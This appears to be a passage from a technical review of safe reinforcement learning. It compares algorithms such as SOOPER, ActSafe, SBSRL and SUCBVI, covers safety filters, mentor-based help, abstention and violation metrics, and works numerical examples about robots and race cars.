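Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other algorithms, all starting from the same cautious policy. SAILR also hands control to a backup policy and treats the handover as the end of a run. The other two, CRPO and a primal-dual method that adjusts a penalty on cost during training, are general solvers for constrained problems and don't guarantee safety while learning.

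| Test | Source of the cautious policy | Cost during learning | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks, including robot navigation and a race car | Simulation with different dynamics | Within budget on all five | At least equal to every baseline that kept within budget |
| Cart-pole, seen through camera images | Simulation with different dynamics | Within budget | Near-optimal |
| Robot navigation | 2 million recorded steps | Within budget | Higher than all three baselines |
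| Real remote-controlled race car | Simulator | Within budget | About twice that of the cautious policy |

The simulated costs were generally averages over 128 runs, so "within budget" doesn't mean that every run stayed within budget. The averages were also undiscounted, although the theorem concerns discounted cost.

On the real car, the agent had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, sending commands 60 times a second despite delays in the steering and the position measurements. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. The average cost stayed within the limit throughout, which is good evidence that the method can work outside simulation. The doubling of the return is harder to interpret because it depends on how cautious the starting policy was.

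Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER under conditions that the theory doesn't cover. They added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to each action, on a scale from −1 to 1, although the cautious starting policies had been trained without any. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five simulated tasks, with no loss of performance. In another navigation task, it reached optimal performance from three starting policies with different degrees of caution. Wendl and colleagues attribute the results under disturbance to the starting policies being cautious enough, so the designer still has to judge how cautious a starting policy must be.

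### Exploring first, or sampling many models

ActSafe and SOOPER, two other algorithms from overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, solve the same kind of constrained problem and likewise do more than restrict exploration. In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) have the agent ignore reward for a fixed number of episodes. In each one, it considers only policies that meet the budget under the worst plausible model, and picks the one that could encounter the most uncertainty under any plausible model. It is pessimistic about safety and optimistic about the dynamics. As the model improves, more policies qualify, and in a second stage the agent maximises reward among them. As and colleagues prove that every episode meets the budget with high probability and that the final policy is nearly the best one the agent can safely reach. The number of exploratory episodes in their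 bound grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64. On pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version without pessimism did, but earned more reward in the end. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues first let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data without penalising unsafe behaviour. After that, it broke the limits much less than the baselines did. Wendl and colleagues object that the agent can perform arbitrarily badly during the first stage, which SOOPER avoids by pursuing reward from the start.

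Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that uncertainty penalties like SOOPER's can make an agent too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite set of possible environments from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened budget in every one of them. If a policy costs 4, 6 and 9 in three sampled environments and the tightened budget is 8, SBSRL rejects it, although its average cost is within the budget. For exploration, SBSRL requires each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. A policy chosen purely for reward often meets this requirement anyway, and learning stops when no safe policy can meet it. On the pendulum task, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five exploratory episodes. It kept within the budget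 on both the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, while a version that checked only the average model did not. On a real race car, trained with three random seeds starting from recorded drives, SBSRL improved on the starting policy and stayed safe throughout, while the average-model version had higher costs.

The safety proof for SBSRL requires at least one sampled environment to be close to the real one, and the number of samples needed for this is

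$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)}$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ bounds how far the real dynamics can differ from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With $\delta = 0.05$, $B = 2$ and $\phi = 1$, the formula gives about 1,200 samples for two state variables and about 490,000 for four. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in the pendulum and cart-pole tests, and their main results there come from a faster sampling method that the proof doesn't cover. On the race car they replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks, a version they describe as a heuristic without the theoretical guarantees.

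## What restricted exploration does to the final policy

SBSRL stops learning when no policy it accepts as safe would give it new information, so it may never learn about a better policy it rejected. Other restrictions on exploration carry the same risk. For example, Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the maximum expected return only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A filter doesn't change the agent's goal of maximising expected return, but it can break this condition by blocking some trials.

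### Rules that leave the optimum within reach

In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, Chen (2023) worked out when a restriction still lets Q-learning find the optimal values. Most filters are static, so an action they forbid in a state stays forbidden on every visit. Chen's supervisor permits or forbids an action depending on how the agent reached the state. For example, a wheeled robot with a faulty motor drive is more likely to fail after two right turns in a row, so the supervisor blocks the second turn but permits a right turn at the same spot if the robot arrived there another way.

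Chen represents the rule as the set $\mathcal{L}$ of action sequences the agent may carry out. The restriction preserves optimality if and only if, for every non-goal state $s$ and every action $a$, some sequence in $\mathcal{L}$ leads to $s$ and can continue with $a$. The agent then has a chance of trying every action in every such state.

Suppose an agent moves on a 4 by 4 grid with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, where a move into a wall leaves it in place. The agent must never move right twice in a row. If it has just moved right into the second square of the top row, it can't move right again, but it can reach the same square by going down, right and up, and then move right. Similar detours exist everywhere on the grid, so the rule meets the condition.

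Now suppose the agent may move right only immediately after moving down. No downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right in that row, and the condition fails.

Restricted exploration can stop the agent from reaching the goal, as well as leave a few values unlearned. Suppose every move gives a reward of −1. The agent could still obey the exploration rule and take a shortest path by alternating down and right, which reaches the goal in six moves. But if all value estimates start at zero, the estimate for moving right in the top row stays at zero because the agent never tries it. Every move the agent does try has a negative value. The Q-learning update uses the highest estimate in the next state, so it treats the top row as having no further penalties. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing against the wall in the start square gets an estimate of −1 and moving down gets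 −1.9, so the agent stays in the corner. A designer can avoid this by leaving out permanently forbidden actions when the update takes the highest estimate.

The supervisor doesn't need a model of the environment, but checking the condition in advance requires one, and the environment must be deterministic. The condition preserves the optimum of the unrestricted problem, so the final policy may include two right turns in a row, which is a problem if the motor is still faulty. A rule that keeps the agent out of a state altogether always fails the condition, and this is the main limitation for safety. Chen's result therefore applies to dangerous sequences of actions, but not to dangerous states such as a cliff.

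### Treating the filter as part of the environment

When a state is permanently off limits, the agent can at most find the best policy that avoids it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a safety filter needn't stop the agent from finding that policy. They treat the filter as part of the environment. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, the filter carries out a safe one, and the agent credits the result to the action it proposed. The delivery robot with the stairwell map instead credited the action it carried out, so its estimates for forbidden actions never changed. In the filtered environment, the agent can propose any action in any state, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems with bounded rewards also converges. The resulting policy, run through the same filter, earns as much as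 the best policy that never enters a failure state.

The theorem requires a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The filter must also stay the same over time, which rules out filters that change as the agent learns, such as RCRL's. In simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and the filtered agents' final performance matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter.

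Suppose the delivery robot also has a third route, which passes two metres from the stairs, never leads to a fall and is worth 8.5. A perfect filter blocks only the short route, and the robot learns to take the third route. If the engineer marks the danger zone too wide and blocks the third route as well, the robot settles on the long route, worth 8. It then loses half a point per trip for as long as the filter stays in place, however long it trains. The theorem rules out a loss from filtering only when the designer knows exactly where the danger begins.

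The filter also has to stay on after training. The agent gets the same reward for proposing a forbidden action as for proposing its safe substitute, so it has no reason to prefer the safe one. If the engineer removes the filter, the robot may drive straight to the stairs.

### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to find the optimum in any environment will be destroyed or incapacitated in dangerous ones. The setting is broader than a Markov decision process. Observations and rewards may depend on the entire history through any computable probability rule, and the environment never resets. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

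An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. The weak version requires this only on average over time. Both standards are lenient, since an agent that has fallen into a pit meets them if it does as well as possible from there.

The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to bring about its own destruction. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

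The proof compares two environments. Suppose an agent jumps off a ledge ten times and then stops for good. A second environment is identical to the real one, except that an eleventh jump brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it also stops after ten jumps in the second environment and misses that reward. It therefore fails the standard of being optimal in every environment, which it could meet only by continuing to jump forever. If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent over 100 jumps and 0.004 per cent over 1,000.

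An agent can be "incapacitated" without becoming less useful. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing. The same is true of a delivery robot in a building with no stairs. The result is more troubling for an agent that has to work near hazards, because losing access to them would make it much less useful.

An agent that weighs the value of information against the reward it expects to lose by exploring avoids this outcome by giving up the guarantee. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to the second action never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying that action once at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100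 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent then stops exploring, so it would miss the rewards if they started at step 200. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

They also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to do so when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. They prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until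 they fell into traps. The guarantee doesn't cover Mentee's own choices between handovers, when a wrong belief could still lead it into a trap.

### How much harm is unavoidable

Even an agent with more modest aims needs some prior knowledge or outside help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know in advance which is which. An agent that picks at random is wrong half the time, and any fixed choice is wrong in one of the two possible worlds. A confidence bound doesn't solve the problem, because if an action needs 38 clean tries before the agent may take it, someone still has to make those tries.

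Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around this into three groups: assuming that every error is recoverable, for example because the environment resets; giving the agent prior knowledge, such as a safe policy; and letting the agent ask for help. They criticise asymptotic optimality for hiding the problem, because an agent that chooses Hell counts as successful once it is there.

Their own algorithm asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states, much as PI-SRL hands control to its baseline. They prove that both the number of requests and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$. The proof doesn't require resets and allows infinitely many states. With $n$ state variables, the bound on the total loss grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With one state variable, halving the bound on the average loss per step takes 16 times as many steps. With twelve,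 as in the helicopter task, it takes about 67 million times as many.

An agent that starts with a safe policy can avoid violations with high probability. SOOPER uses such a policy to keep its expected cost within the budget in every episode. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for an agent with several objectives. The agent follows a known safe policy while it makes its first estimates, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it uses afterwards is safe.

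Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, study an agent with no such policy. It can't avoid violations altogether, so they bound the total. Each state has a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if the cost exceeds a limit $\tau$. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the total violation is

$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\{c(s_h^k) - \tau,\; 0\}$$

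where $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$. As with SVAE's limit, safe steps don't offset unsafe ones, so with a limit of 0.5, a step that costs 0.1 followed by one that costs 0.9 adds 0.4 to the total.

SUCBVI treats every state as safe until the data show otherwise. It also works backwards to find and avoid states that look safe but where every action may lead to an unsafe state. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T = HK$ steps, the total violation is at most on the order of $\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2$, ignoring logarithms. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed gap, the $\sqrt{ST}$ term becomes $S$ divided by the gap, and the bound no longer grows with $T$.

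The term $S^2AH^2$ covers the times an action leads to a state that the agent hasn't seen it lead to before. For 100 states, four actions and episodes of 20 steps, it comes to 16 million. Since each step adds at most 1 to the violation, the bound is uninformative for runs of fewer than 16 million steps. The term is a worst case, though, because it allows for every action leading to every state.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than $\sqrt{ST}$ on every problem. For example, a building might have 100 rooms and a cost limit of 0.5. The first room is safe but earns nothing. Every other room earns 1 point per step and has a cost just over the limit, except that in some versions of the building one of these rooms is exactly at the limit and therefore safe. The agent can measure a room's cost only by being there, and the measurements are noisy.

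With a million steps, two thirds of them spent in rooms, the excess in the proof is about 0.006. Detecting so small a difference in a single room takes tens of thousands of measurements, but the agent can take fewer than 7,000 per room. If it stays in the first room, it gets almost no reward in the versions where another room is safe. If it tries the others and none is safe, it repeatedly exceeds the limit. Spending half its room time in them would add up to a violation of about 2,000, although no single step exceeds the limit by more than 0.006.

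The unavoidable $\sqrt{ST}$ therefore comes from many tiny violations. Large, obvious dangers are easier to learn, as the bound with a fixed gap shows, but the agent still has to experience them first. These bounds make sense only for harm the agent survives, such as a motor running slightly too hot.

### Declining to act

An agent that is allowed to abstain can sometimes keep its mistakes small without a mentor. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent whose existing policy works in familiar situations. In each round, the agent sees a situation $x$, described by $n$ numbers, and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to the policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent learns nothing from abstaining.

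Two assumptions connect unfamiliar situations to familiar ones. Committing has a positive reward at the origin, which represents the most familiar situation, and that reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Committing in a situation at distance 5 therefore has a reward no lower than $-5L$, even if the agent has never seen a similar situation.

An agent needs to be cautious in this setting. If very distant situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, always committing in the first round can lead to an infinite expected loss. But a cautious agent can also do badly. Suppose every situation lies at distance $T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and committing either always earns 1 or always loses about $LT$. An agent that never commits may miss $T$ points, and one that commits even once may lose about $LT$, so no algorithm can guarantee a small loss in both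 cases.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains in situations farther than $\ln T$ from the origin. It divides the region inside this cutoff into small cubes and commits in each one until the data show that committing there is harmful. The bound on its expected total loss, compared with always making the better choice, has two parts. The part for situations inside the cutoff grows like $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms, and increases with $L$ and with the noise in the rewards. The part for situations outside the cutoff is $T$ times the probability that a situation falls there. Both parts grow more slowly than $T$ if the situations come independently from a fixed distribution. If one situation in a hundred lies beyond the cutoff, the agent gives up at most 0.01 points per round on average by abstaining there.

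For a million rounds the cutoff is about 13.8, so the agent can lose up to about $14L$ before noise on a single commitment, and slightly more in cubes that straddle the cutoff. The guarantee allows a loss of this size. Inside the cutoff, the agent is optimistic about untested situations, so a designer has to make sure that nothing there is fatal. The cutoff is larger for longer runs, which makes the agent willing to try stranger situations. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only relative to a given number of rounds, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. The algorithm also needs to know $L$ and the noise level in advance.

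### Counting harm during training

Total violation is one of several ways to measure the harm done during learning. Benchmarks often report the average cost of the finished policy, which excludes that harm. Another common measure, the cost rate, is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. It includes the harm but doesn't distinguish one long violation from many short ones.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure based on consecutive unsafe steps, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode $\tau$ (here an episode, not a cost limit), they divide the longest run of unsafe steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, by the episode's length $l_\tau$. They then take the highest value in each batch $D$ of episodes, and average over batches:

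$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\Big]$$

Suppose two robots each spend 8 of 50 steps in a forbidden zone. One stays there for 8 steps in a row and scores 0.16. The other never stays for more than 3 steps at a time and scores 0.06. Eckel and colleagues argue that the second robot explores better, because prolonged violations do more harm and the agent learns where the boundary is from brief crossings.

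In the experiments, the measure is calculated separately for each third of training, averaging only the worst tenth of the batches. The experiments compare algorithms on simulated tasks in which an agent has to move around a forbidden zone. CPO is Constrained Policy Optimization, and WCSAC is the risk-averse method that ORAC extends. TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag add an adjustable penalty on cost to the standard algorithms TRPO and SAC. The results are averages over three random seeds.

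| Task and method | Cost rate in training | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Average cost of final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D-3 (limit 5): CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| Circle2D-3: WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Circle2D-3: TRPO-Lag | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| SafetyPointCircle1 (limit 25): TRPO-Lag | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 74.73 |
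| SafetyPointCircle1: SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 182.40 |

In Circle2D-3, CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate. CPO's longest violations are much shorter late in training, but WCSAC's final policy is far safer. The ranking reverses in SafetyPointCircle1, where SAC-Lag has about twice TRPO-Lag's cost rate but a lower EMCC throughout.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the batches differ in size. In SafetyPointCircle1, TRPO-Lag collects 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lag only one, so EMCC takes the worst of 20 episodes for TRPO-Lag and the only episode for SAC-Lag. If each episode had a 5 per cent chance of a long violation, a batch of 20 would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one. The comparison between CPO and WCSAC is more convincing, because CPO has the lower EMCC even though its batches have ten episodes and WCSAC's have one.

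An agent that no longer avoids unsafe states can also have a low EMCC. In Circle2D-3, TRPO-Lag takes the shortest path through the forbidden zone. Its final policy has a cost of 9 per episode, nearly twice the limit, but 9 consecutive steps out of 50 give an EMCC of only 0.18. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost over training, which would show the cost staying above the limit.

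Counting consecutive unsafe steps suits harm that builds up over time, such as speeding or overheating. If the delivery robot falls down the stairs on the last step of a 50-step trip, the run is one unsafe step long and the score is 0.02, the lowest above zero for a trip of that length. The number of falls during training is a more useful measure for such accidents.
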